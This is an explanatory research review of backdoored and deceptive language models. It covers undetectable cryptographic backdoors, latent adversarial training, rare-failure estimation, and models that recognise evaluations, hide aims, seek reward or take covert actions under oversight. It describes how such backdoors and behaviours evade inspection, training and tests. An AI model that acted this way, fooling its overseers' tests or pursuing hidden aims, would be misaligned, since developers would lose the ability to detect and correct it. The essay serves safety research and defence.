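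Searches for real triggers often get some feedback. A red team reconstructed approximate versions of the triggers in the backdoored models used by Sheshadri and colleagues. For very rare behaviors, though, directed search is unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested two search methods on outputs that small language models produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. For the rarest outputs, the searches often found no input that produced them.

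An attacker can also build a trigger that gives no useful feedback. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a check for a *digital signature*, a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid for that message, the check overrides the classifier and approves the loan. The company can then sell customers a tiny change to their applications that gets the loan approved, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

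Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can be altered so that, without a secret key, no efficient search can find even one input on which it differs from the original. Adversarial training on inputs therefore cannot reach the hidden behavior. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

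### Flipping the switch without the key

Latent adversarial training (LAT) offers a way around this. In Jermyn's example, a model misbehaves only when it sees the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can find the solution, but checking one is easy, and the model has to do this itself. Some of its activations therefore represent whether the solution is correct, and the adversary only has to change them from "incorrect" to "correct".

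The same attack would work on the bank's classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who can look inside the network, and the check produces a single yes or no. The adversary can change that one value instead of guessing a valid signature, however many possible signatures there are.

It still has to find that value, and as the gate model showed, gradients may not lead there. Trying the values one by one is feasible, because a network with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer has 131,072 of them per token. But if the switch depends on three activations changing together, there are about $3.8\times10^{14}$ combinations, more than the number of ten-letter strings. Attacking activations therefore has a large advantage over guessing inputs only if the switch is simple or a gradient leads to it.

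The experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues support this reply for simple triggers in small models, since LAT greatly weakened most of the backdoors without using their keywords. The experiments don't test Jermyn's case, because the keywords were ordinary strings that a red team could partly reconstruct.

Jermyn himself worried that a model's internal calculations might be encrypted, meaning that changing activations in one place would not reliably control the output. He thought this unlikely in models that are not trying to deceive anyone, because researchers have found meaningful structure inside many kinds of network. But he was concerned about deceptive models, so he wanted to start LAT early, when the deception might still consist of a simple circuit that detects training and a switch connected to it.

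One commenter on Jermyn's post responded to the worry that LAT itself encourages scrambling by saying that a model could scramble its internals on purpose only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. That seems right about deliberate scrambling, but gradient descent raised the threshold in the gate model without the model intending it.

### What a model has to practice

The search would be much easier if Christiano is right that any competent part of a model must have been used during training. A malign failure requires competence, so it would have to use computation that also runs on the training distribution but produces a different result under different conditions. Developers could then study what the model does on its training data instead of imagining every possible input.

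He illustrated this with aliens who breed humans to solve mathematics problems. The humans solve every problem, and judging from their behavior, they seem completely reliable. If the aliens could read the humans' minds, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument seemed to assume AI systems would not generalize well beyond their training data. He had some sympathy for that assumption but little confidence in it, especially for general intelligence. Christiano answered that he was not assuming this. He said a model may behave intelligently on entirely new inputs, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something useful in training. Shah accepted the clarification and said he had misread a sentence.

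Shah's broader doubt is harder to answer. He saw no guarantee that tools for looking inside a model would reveal every way it could fail, in a form people could understand. He had a similar doubt about adversarial training. An adversary with enough extra information might find all the failures that matter, but he thought it would be very hard to know whether it had.

Some evidence suggests that different triggers share computation. Iwahana and colleagues compared backdoors that made models answer harmful requests and found that even very different triggers changed the activations in similar directions. But shared computation also makes correction harder. If a trigger makes a model insert security holes, training has to break that link without destroying the model's general ability to write code, and ordinary examples may exercise the link very little.

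The bank's signature check runs on every application, as Christiano's argument would predict for a malign failure, but it always returns "invalid" on ordinary applications. Someone who only recorded the network's activity would therefore see nothing wrong. To notice the problem, they would have to understand what the check is for.

A rare failure need not even involve an unusual event inside the model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give an example that Thomas Read found. Each input is a list of zeros and ones, writing two terms side by side means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". With four inputs, the normal and backdoored formulas are

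$$f = x_4x_3, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1\lor x_4x_2)\,x_2\lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

The two formulas give the same answer on 15 of the 16 possible inputs and differ only on (1, 1, 1, 0). With 30 input variables instead of four, the same pattern produces two formulas that differ on one input in about a billion. Yet every "and" and every "or" in the backdoored formula receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a developer would find no part that, like the gate, stays idle until the trigger arrives.

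Rewriting the long formula as $x_1x_2\cdots x_{29}\lor x_{30}x_{29}$ reveals the rare condition. The first part is 1 on about one input in 540 million. So the developer needs to simplify the computation before looking for rare events in it, and nobody knows how to do that for a large neural network.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has all the weights and training data. They used networks with one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output layer. The malicious trainer runs the normal algorithm on the right data and tampers only with the random numbers, which puts a secret pattern in the hidden layer's weights. Adding a matching key to any input then reverses its classification.

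For one type of network, telling these weights from truly random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For another type, which uses ReLUs, it is as hard as sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern in noisy data. If these problems are hard, no efficient inspection can find the backdoor.

LAT would have another problem with the first type. The key flips the sign of every hidden activation, which reverses the output, but this would reverse the output of a clean network too. An adversary strong enough to imitate the trigger would therefore defeat any model, so its success would not show whether the model has a backdoor.

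These proofs don't extend to networks whose hidden layers are trained by gradient descent, which include language models. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoors could be made to survive such training. They do show how to rebuild any network so that gradient descent can't change it, which means a signature backdoor can survive. The rebuilt network has one more layer, is similar in size and gives identical outputs, but its gradient is zero for every weight, whatever the loss.

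Suppose a network stores a weight redundantly, as three copies, and uses the middle value. If all three copies are 1 and one of them changes slightly, the middle value is still 1. The gradient measures the effect of changing each copy separately, so it is zero for all three. In the original gate model, one example containing the trigger was enough to produce a gradient, but with this redundancy even that example produces none. However, a developer would soon notice that training had no effect on anything, and in this simple version, adding a little random noise to the copies would restore the gradient.

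A user can also partly defend against a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the classifier's answers. Tiny changes to the input then make little difference, which protects against triggers that are small compared with the noise. But a malicious trainer who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate.

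### When a defender can recognize a trigger

Christiano and colleagues give the defender an easier task. Instead of searching for the trigger or judging the whole model, the defender only has to decide whether one particular input is the trigger. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
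3. The attacker builds a backdoored function $f^*$ that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The choice in step 2 has to be random, because an attacker who could pick the trigger in advance could make the two cases look exactly alike.

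In this game, a rarer trigger can be easier to defend against. The defender learns new functions from small samples of the suspect function's answers. Because the trigger is rare, most of these samples don't contain it, so the new functions tend to give the normal answer. The defender runs them on the input in question and raises an alarm if most of their answers differ from the suspect function's.

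With unlimited computing time, the chance of error is roughly proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. If $d$ is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the method in the proof is wrong about 1.5% of the time. But a network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions, and then the guarantee is no better than a coin flip.

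Real defenders also have limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that for general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the trigger. The proof assumes one-way functions and a cryptographic tool called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two identically behaving programs a rewritten version came from. The attacker uses this tool to hide the one altered answer.

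Defense is easy for some simpler functions, such as decision trees. A decision tree answers a series of yes-or-no questions about its input until it reaches an answer. Only about one random input in a billion follows a given path of 30 questions. To change the answer on very few inputs, an attacker usually has to add a long path, so the defender can check whether an input's path is unusually long. This takes no more work than running the tree once. The defense works by examining how the tree reached its answer, and Christiano and colleagues hope for similar defenses for other kinds of function.

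Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation their proof uses, though they think a trained network could easily be obscure in a looser sense. A network's developer also has the full record of its training, which the defender in the game lacks. But a trigger that arises in training need not resemble a random input. It might be the model's own judgment that it is no longer in training.

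### Estimating failures without finding them

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating how likely a model is to fail catastrophically, without finding an input that makes it fail. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use SHA-256 to show how this could succeed where search fails. SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a model misbehaves only if these bits match a stored pattern. Finding a text that matches is hopeless, but if we treat the bits as random, the probability of a match is $2^{-256}$. That estimate applies to accidental matches, but not if someone chose the pattern to match a text they already have.

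An estimate of the expected loss can also supply a gradient that ordinary samples do not. Suppose that in the gate model, $w\cdot h$ is normally distributed on ordinary inputs, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The gate opens above 1, which is five standard deviations from the mean, so it opens on about 3 inputs in 10 million. A developer who runs 1,000 inputs will almost certainly not see it open, but they can measure the spread of $w\cdot h$ and use it to estimate the expected loss from the rare inputs that open the gate. This estimate depends on $b$, $w$ and $c$, so gradient descent can reduce it, and the developer can give it more weight if the failure would be very harmful.

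The estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the standard deviation is really 0.21, the gate opens more than three times as often. In the original gate model, $w\cdot h$ was exactly 0 on every ordinary input, so the measured standard deviation and the estimate would both be zero.

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a random input would make a particular token a language model's top choice, using models with one, two and four layers. To get reference values, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through the models. One group of methods used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search's effect on the token's frequency. If the token normally appears once in a million inputs but the search makes it appear half the time, each success counts as two millionths, so the average is still one in a million.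 The other group extrapolated from the activations that ordinary inputs produce. Both groups did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

Parulekar and Liu found a weakness in that result. When the search finds no input that triggers the behavior, importance sampling estimates its probability as zero, which is the most dangerous mistake for a safety test. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates, using a measure that can handle zeros.

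One method estimates the probability of a very rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice. It discards the lowest-scoring sets, copies the rest, and changes the copies at random while keeping them plausible for ordinary inputs. It then repeats the process with a higher cutoff. If a tenth of the sets pass each of nine cutoffs, the estimated probability is one in a billion.

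When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the best earlier activation-based method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might reasonably prefer that bias.

This is far from a safety test for a chatbot. The largest model had four layers, the inputs were random tokens rather than sentences, and the event was a single output token. Some of the activations may not correspond to any possible text, which is also a problem with LAT. The reference values are uncertain too, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and not as a guarantee.

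In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of simple networks with random weights, over inputs that follow a bell curve, without running any inputs. For each layer, their method calculates the average activations, how the activations vary together, and how far their distribution departs from a bell curve, then uses these to calculate the same quantities for the next layer.

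In networks with four hidden layers, the calculation took about as much compute as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling is worse than guessing a probability of zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error stayed below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, and it remained the best method tested until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

Wu and colleagues see this as a route to training against dangerous events that never appear in the data. They have used such estimates to train a small network to imitate another network with random weights. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. But their accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and training gives the weights structure, including any backdoor, that the calculation does not account for.

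Researchers can already estimate the probability of rare replies to a known prompt in ordinary chat models. Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where plain sampling would usually find no harmful replies. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

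The estimates apply only to the prompts tested, and even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. If none of the prompts contains a backdoor's trigger, an accurate estimate will be low even though the backdoor is still there.

Extending these methods to hidden triggers in large models would require a much better understanding of trained networks. Christiano, executive director of the Alignment Research Center, notes in *Returning to ARC* that nobody can predict from the workings of GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple, randomly generated math problems. People have to run it and count. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

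## Do results on planted backdoors carry over to a model that hides its aims?

Nearly all the evidence on removing backdoors comes from models in which researchers planted one. Many AI safety researchers worry about a different case, called *deceptive alignment* or *scheming*, in which a model has an unintended aim and behaves well in training so that it can pursue the aim later. This would look much like a backdoor triggered by the end of supervision, but nobody would have planted it, and that could change how well adversarial training and LAT work.

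### What a planted backdoor leaves out

A planted backdoor often has an arbitrary string as its trigger, whereas a scheming model would rely on a judgment such as "I am no longer being tested". This difference could help LAT, because the model has to make the judgment repeatedly, and ordinary inputs may already bring it partway to misbehaving. In the gate model, if $w\cdot h$ is 0.7 on ordinary inputs instead of 0, a disturbance of length 0.5 can open the gate, rather than one longer than 1. Developers can also write prompts that resemble real use, but they are unlikely to guess an arbitrary string.

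A judgment is harder to remove, however, because it can draw on dozens of details at once, and a capable model might act only on evidence that developers cannot fake. It also depends on knowledge the model needs for honest work, since an assistant should be able to tell whether it is editing a practice file or a live system.

The unwanted behavior differs too. Planted backdoors mostly produce a fixed response or one kind of misbehavior, while a model with its own aim could weaken a security check in one task and leave out an important finding in another. This flexibility makes correction harder, because a targeted adversary needs a rough example of the behavior it is meant to find. But planning takes a lot of computation, and if Christiano is right that competent computation must have done something useful in training, gradient descent can act on some of it. Corrections may also spread further.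 When Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor, others that changed the model's general behavior often stopped working too, while those that produced a fixed sentence survived.

Researchers usually add a backdoor to a finished model. An aim that formed during the main training would have developed with the model's abilities and might share many weights with them. Ordinary training would adjust those weights more often, which could weaken the aim by accident. But removing the aim could also damage the abilities, and the aim might be harder to remove than a backdoor added by a short round of fine-tuning.

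### Fifteen backdoors and unrelated training

In 2026, the team that ran the sleeper agents replication tested how easily unrelated fine-tuning removes planted backdoors. They made test models from a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using fifteen backdoors. Some triggers were arbitrary tags, and others had a meaning, such as "Cats: True". The triggered behaviors included insulting the user, answering in Spanish and mentioning cats.

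One team planted each backdoor, and another tried to remove it without training on the trigger, mostly by training the model to talk like a pirate. The second team then compared how much of the backdoor behavior and how much of the model's mathematical ability remained. Replacing a tenth of the model's answers with gibberish would make any behavior 10% rarer, but it would also lower the model's mathematics score by 10%. A removal method therefore has to reduce the backdoor behavior by a larger percentage than it reduces the mathematics score.

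How the backdoor was put into the model made a large difference to whether training removed it. Some backdoors were only instructions in a system prompt. When the model saw that prompt in every conversation, including during pirate training, the training removed the backdoor with no loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the instructions appeared only during testing, the backdoor mostly survived pirate training, but it did not survive training the model to answer normally when users asked for pirate talk.

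Researchers often save computation by freezing a model's weights and training a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a much smaller set of weights added to them. Unrelated training removed backdoors planted with adapters far more easily than backdoors planted by training all the weights. Larger adapters produced backdoors closer in durability to those from full training. In the models with more durable backdoors, pirate training reduced the unwanted behavior by only about 25% on average before mathematical ability fell by 10%.

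The researchers also checked whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned last. They trained a Llama model on the questions and answers of a knowledge test, and it still reproduced most of the answers after pirate training. But memorized answers may be easier to preserve than a complex behavior, so this result doesn't rule out that pirate training erases recently learned behaviors.

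The fifteen backdoors also give some evidence on the other differences. There was no significant difference between arbitrary and meaningful triggers, or between fixed and open-ended responses. But backdoors were harder to remove when the trigger openly asked for the behavior, as in "Please mention cats in your response". Removing such a backdoor would mean teaching the model to ignore a plain request. A hidden aim that relied on abilities the model uses all the time might be hard to remove for the same reason. Longer training and the choice of optimizer, which had mattered in the sleeper agents replication, made no clear difference here.

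A removal method's success means little unless the method outperforms unrelated fine-tuning. If training a model to talk like a pirate removes a backdoor, a sophisticated defense that also removes it may show only that the backdoor was fragile. The methods of Sheshadri and colleagues and of Bouger and colleagues passed a version of this test, since most of the backdoors survived the comparison training. But that training was closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to pirate training, which is a tougher test.

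### Test models differ from one another

Researchers use *model organism*, a term from biology, to mean a model they have deliberately given a fault. *Three types of model organism* separates them by purpose. Worst-case models, which include sleeper agents, are meant to make the defender's problem at least as hard as the real one, so a defense that works on them should also work in reality. Natural models show how a fault could arise in realistic training. Constructed models have the feared property built in so that researchers can study how such a system behaves.

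The worst-case argument depends on having good reason to believe that the test model is harder to correct than a naturally misaligned one. Planted backdoors that disappear when a model learns to talk like a pirate don't provide that reason. A reader of the post argued more generally that test models can show that a failure is possible but can never show that it is impossible.

Even small choices in building a test model can change the result. The researchers who studied the fifteen backdoors also trained Qwen3-32B to deliberately give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The password let them confirm that the model could still solve the problems. It also made the model's full performance easier to restore, and the sabotage was harder to remove when fewer training examples included the password. Their best guess is that training the model to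 answer honestly when given the password had kept honest answers easy to bring back.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in how easily tools that look inside a model can identify its hidden behavior. They built 61 test models with about a billion weights each, using seven training techniques. The results depended strongly on the training objective, the behavior, the type of model and how the researchers generated the data. Much of the variation remained after they accounted for how strongly each model showed its behavior. The hidden behavior was often harder to identify when examples of it were part of the model's normal post-training instead of a separate round at the end. These experiments tested identification, not removal, but they suggest that behaviors added late are unusually easy targets.

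Good behavior can be just as fragile. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied a version of Qwen3-32B that had learned to act on a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to kill someone or copy itself elsewhere in fictional scenarios. Later fine-tuning on harmless data erased this improvement but left the model's abilities intact. The improvement lasted better when the researchers first trained the model on documents about the philosophy, or when they mixed in Qwen's own answers to general questions.

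This matters for LAT because its corrections are usually late additions too. If a model's misalignment formed early and the correction came at the end, further training might undo the correction first. Experiments with planted backdoors can't test this, because the backdoor and its correction are both recent.

### When a model recognizes the test

Adversarial training against scheming usually needs invented scenarios, such as a fictional company whose AI has a chance to avoid being shut down. The model may learn to recognize such scenarios.

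Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it thinks its situation is more than 50% likely to be real. It judges an invented scenario 60% likely to be real, so it misbehaves and gets corrected. Training might weaken its tendency to misbehave. It might instead raise the cutoff to 70%, or teach the model to notice what was artificial about the scenario and lower its estimate to 30%. Any of these changes would eliminate the error in training, but only weakening the tendency would help in a situation that the model considers 99% likely to be real. More convincing scenarios would make it harder for training to eliminate the error in the other two ways.

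*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this argument about testing in general. If a model can tell tests from real use, harder tests may shift its failures to real use instead of exposing them. The cues can be as slight as a prompt's formatting or the available tools, and several weak cues together may be enough. Red-teamers, by contrast, tend to treat failures as rare events that a wide enough search will find.

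OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive AI, ran into this problem in 2025 when they trained models not to scheme. They measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule. Adding or removing thoughts about being tested in the models' written reasoning changed the rate of covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning about being tested made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement after anti-scheming training may therefore have come from models recognizing the tests.

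Training that did not target scheming also taught models to recognize tests. The same review reports that models mentioned being tested more often as reinforcement learning went on, with a large increase after training that aimed only to improve their abilities. So leaving invented scenarios out of training would not keep a model from learning to recognize them.

Later evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. One group cited in the review found that reasoning aloud about a test had little effect on how open-weight models behaved on benchmarks. Another group fine-tuned models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without mentioning that they were in a test. A developer who only searches a model's reasoning for the word "test" could miss this. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters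 for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. They use *metagaming* to mean any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. OpenAI warns that such reasoning may stop appearing in what a model writes as training continues.

Researchers have begun to build test models that recognize an evaluation without saying so. The model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* produces a marker when it recognizes an evaluation, but its training discourages it from mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. It recognizes evaluations from cues in the prompt about as well as the original model does, without a planted trigger. This is closer to a scheming model's judgment than a backdoor that responds to an arbitrary tag.

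*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) tracks how readily a model suspects it is being tested over the course of training that leaves it behaving differently under oversight. When asked directly, the original model called nearly every episode a test. Fine-tuning on invented documents and examples made it much less suspicious. Reinforcement learning then raised its suspicion again, but not to the original level. Every trained version was more likely to suspect a test when told in the prompt that someone was watching. The model rarely mentioned these suspicions in its reasoning.

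Santos-Grueiro tried to remove the cues instead of the behavior. A *probe*, which is a small classifier, reads the network's activations and guesses whether the input comes from a test or from real use. The network trains to do its task while making the probe fail. In outline, the network lowers

$$\ell_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{probe}},$$

while the probe lowers $\ell_{\text{probe}}$. The number $\alpha$ sets how hard the network works to hide the difference. This is another min-max game, with the probe as the adversary.

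The method reduced three kinds of planted misbehavior in open-weight models without measurable harm to their usefulness. Flattery of the user dropped suddenly at a moderate $\alpha$, the same point at which the probe began to fail. The method also reduced insecure coding by a sleeper agent, but the probe could still tell the two situations apart. In some runs, the misbehavior disappeared and then returned as $\alpha$ increased. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the network may store the cue in several places.

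In principle, LAT suits this problem well because its adversary doesn't have to write a convincing scenario. It can take an obviously artificial one and change the activations that represent "this is a test". But LAT would also have trouble if the model stored that cue in several places, because changing one of them may not be enough. And a targeted adversary might find another way to produce the bad output, without changing the model's judgment about the test.

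### What varied training selects for

Adversarial training makes the training data more varied, which normally helps corrections spread. With reinforcement learning, it may have another effect, because training makes highly rewarded replies more common, along with any other traits those replies share.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how strongly a reply shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait can be read from the reply itself, its average level $T$ changes by

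$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

The covariance is positive when replies with the trait gain probability on average. Suppose 20% of replies follow a user's hint. If a training step multiplies the probability of each of those replies by 1.2 and of every other reply by 0.95, the share that follow the hint rises to 24%, even if the reward has no explicit term for following hints.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The equation closely tracked the change.

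It also describes the problem of dormant behavior. If no reply in training shows a trait, $s$ is zero for every reply and the covariance is zero, so selection can neither strengthen nor weaken the trait. Once an adversary elicits the trait, it becomes rarer only if the grader gives it a low score.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

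As a rough illustration, suppose a developer runs 100,000 training episodes. With 10 kinds of task, each gets 10,000 episodes, which may be plenty for the model to learn a skill specific to that task. With 10,000 kinds, each gets only 10, but all 100,000 episodes still give the model practice at working out what the grader will reward.

*Physics of RL*, a post that presents an earlier toy model, reaches a similar result if thinking about reward improves the trained model's score on average and this skill transfers between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One reader objected that thinking about reward has a downside, so training may not favor it if the model still needs the specific skill for every task. Another noted that arithmetic is also useful in many settings but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

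There is some direct evidence that reinforcement learning can have this effect. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described graders as rewarding one style of code and users or developers as preferring another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used a style shows whose preference the model follows. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. When the documents gave users and developers opposing preferences, with no grader involved, the difference stayed small.

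The same method worked in one test of honesty, where a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. The late version's choice to keep the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty, while the early version was affected much less. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in its grading. On one coding style, its average difference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

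The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, Vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ in many ways, so both results can be right.

Each new scenario in adversarial training may teach the model what graders reward without changing its aims. Højmark and colleagues point out that an aligned model and a reward-seeking one can behave identically when graded, so training against misbehavior may change only the model's beliefs about rewards. This risk applies most directly to reinforcement learning on adversarial cases, as in OpenAI's work with GPT-Red. LAT usually trains on fixed good replies or on pairs of replies, so the model has no reward to pursue during that training.

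Variety also favors other general strategies, including sincerely trying to do what the user wants. That strategy earns as much reward as reward seeking if the grader is always right, but less where the grader makes mistakes. Adversarial cases are often hard to judge, so developers who add thousands of them with careless grading could strengthen the reward seeking they are trying to prevent.

Choosing training cases differently may help. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model an agent that follows its training in the cases it trained on and its own preferences everywhere else. Training also shifts those preferences somewhat. The trainer should usually overcorrect, demanding more than the ideal behavior in the trained cases so that the agent's preferences shift further. The trainer should also choose cases whose lessons carry over well to other cases. But if the agent's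 preferences could take any form, these lessons have no value outside the trained cases. A developer who knows nothing about a hidden aim is close to that situation.

Explaining the correction may also make it generalize more widely than adding training cases would. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics problems in a box. It then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. A neutral sentence that didn't mention boxes also raised it, from 10.3% to 62.5%, which the researchers cannot explain.

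### When should the training begin?

Jermyn wanted latent adversarial training to start while any deception was still a simple switch, and he thought it would be too late once a model had learned to deceive robustly. Such a model might be able to influence its own training and rearrange itself so that the switch is much harder to find.

The experiments on planted backdoors provide little evidence about a model that hides its aims, because researchers applied LAT after the backdoor was complete. They show that LAT applied at that stage can weaken simple backdoors in models that do not resist it. Starting earlier would require more computation, since the adversary would have to keep searching as the model changed. Researchers using a targeted adversary would also need to know which misbehavior to target before it existed.

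According to the review in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Olmo 3 hardly ever mentioned being tested during pretraining. It did so much more after supervised fine-tuning, less after DPO, and more again after reinforcement learning. If other models follow the same pattern, LAT would probably have to start before or during fine-tuning to come before the model can recognize tests. The model could also start recognizing tests even earlier, without mentioning them.

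David Wheaton argued in 2023 that deceptive alignment is unlikely to arise, and put the probability below 1% for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society. A deceptive model has to pursue goals, care about what happens after its current training episode, understand what its developers want, and know that it is in training. Wheaton thinks these properties would have to develop in an unlikely order.

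Part of the argument relies on the same limitation of gradient descent that protects a dormant backdoor. Long-term aims and the knowledge that it is in training help a model deceive only when it has both. Let $m$ be how far ahead the model's aims reach and $a$ be how well it understands its situation. If the benefit of deception is proportional to $ma$, its derivative with respect to $m$ is proportional to $a$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is proportional to $m$. When $m$ and $a$ are both zero, neither receives a gradient, just as $b$ received none while the gate was shut.

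Wheaton also expects a model to understand what its developers want before it acquires long-term aims, because its initial training on text teaches concepts such as following directions and ethical limits. A model that aims at a flawed idea of what its developers want cannot be deceiving them, because it doesn't know the idea is flawed. When the flaw leads to a mistake, training can correct the idea. A model that already wanted something unrelated, such as making paperclips, could start pretending as soon as it understood its situation. Early adversarial cases are therefore valuable because they can expose the difference between a model's aim and the intended one while the model still has no reason to hide it.

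The argument about the product has weakened since 2023. Models now recognize tests, and they acquired this ability without needing long-term aims to make it useful. Once $a$ is no longer zero, the gradient for $m$ need not be zero either. The claim that models learn what their developers want early in training has held up better, and it is still a reason to expect ordinary fine-tuning to settle on roughly the right aim.

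Wheaton's estimate also leaves out models that pursue reward directly, which the essay treats as a separate danger. Such a model can behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it, even without a long-term plan.
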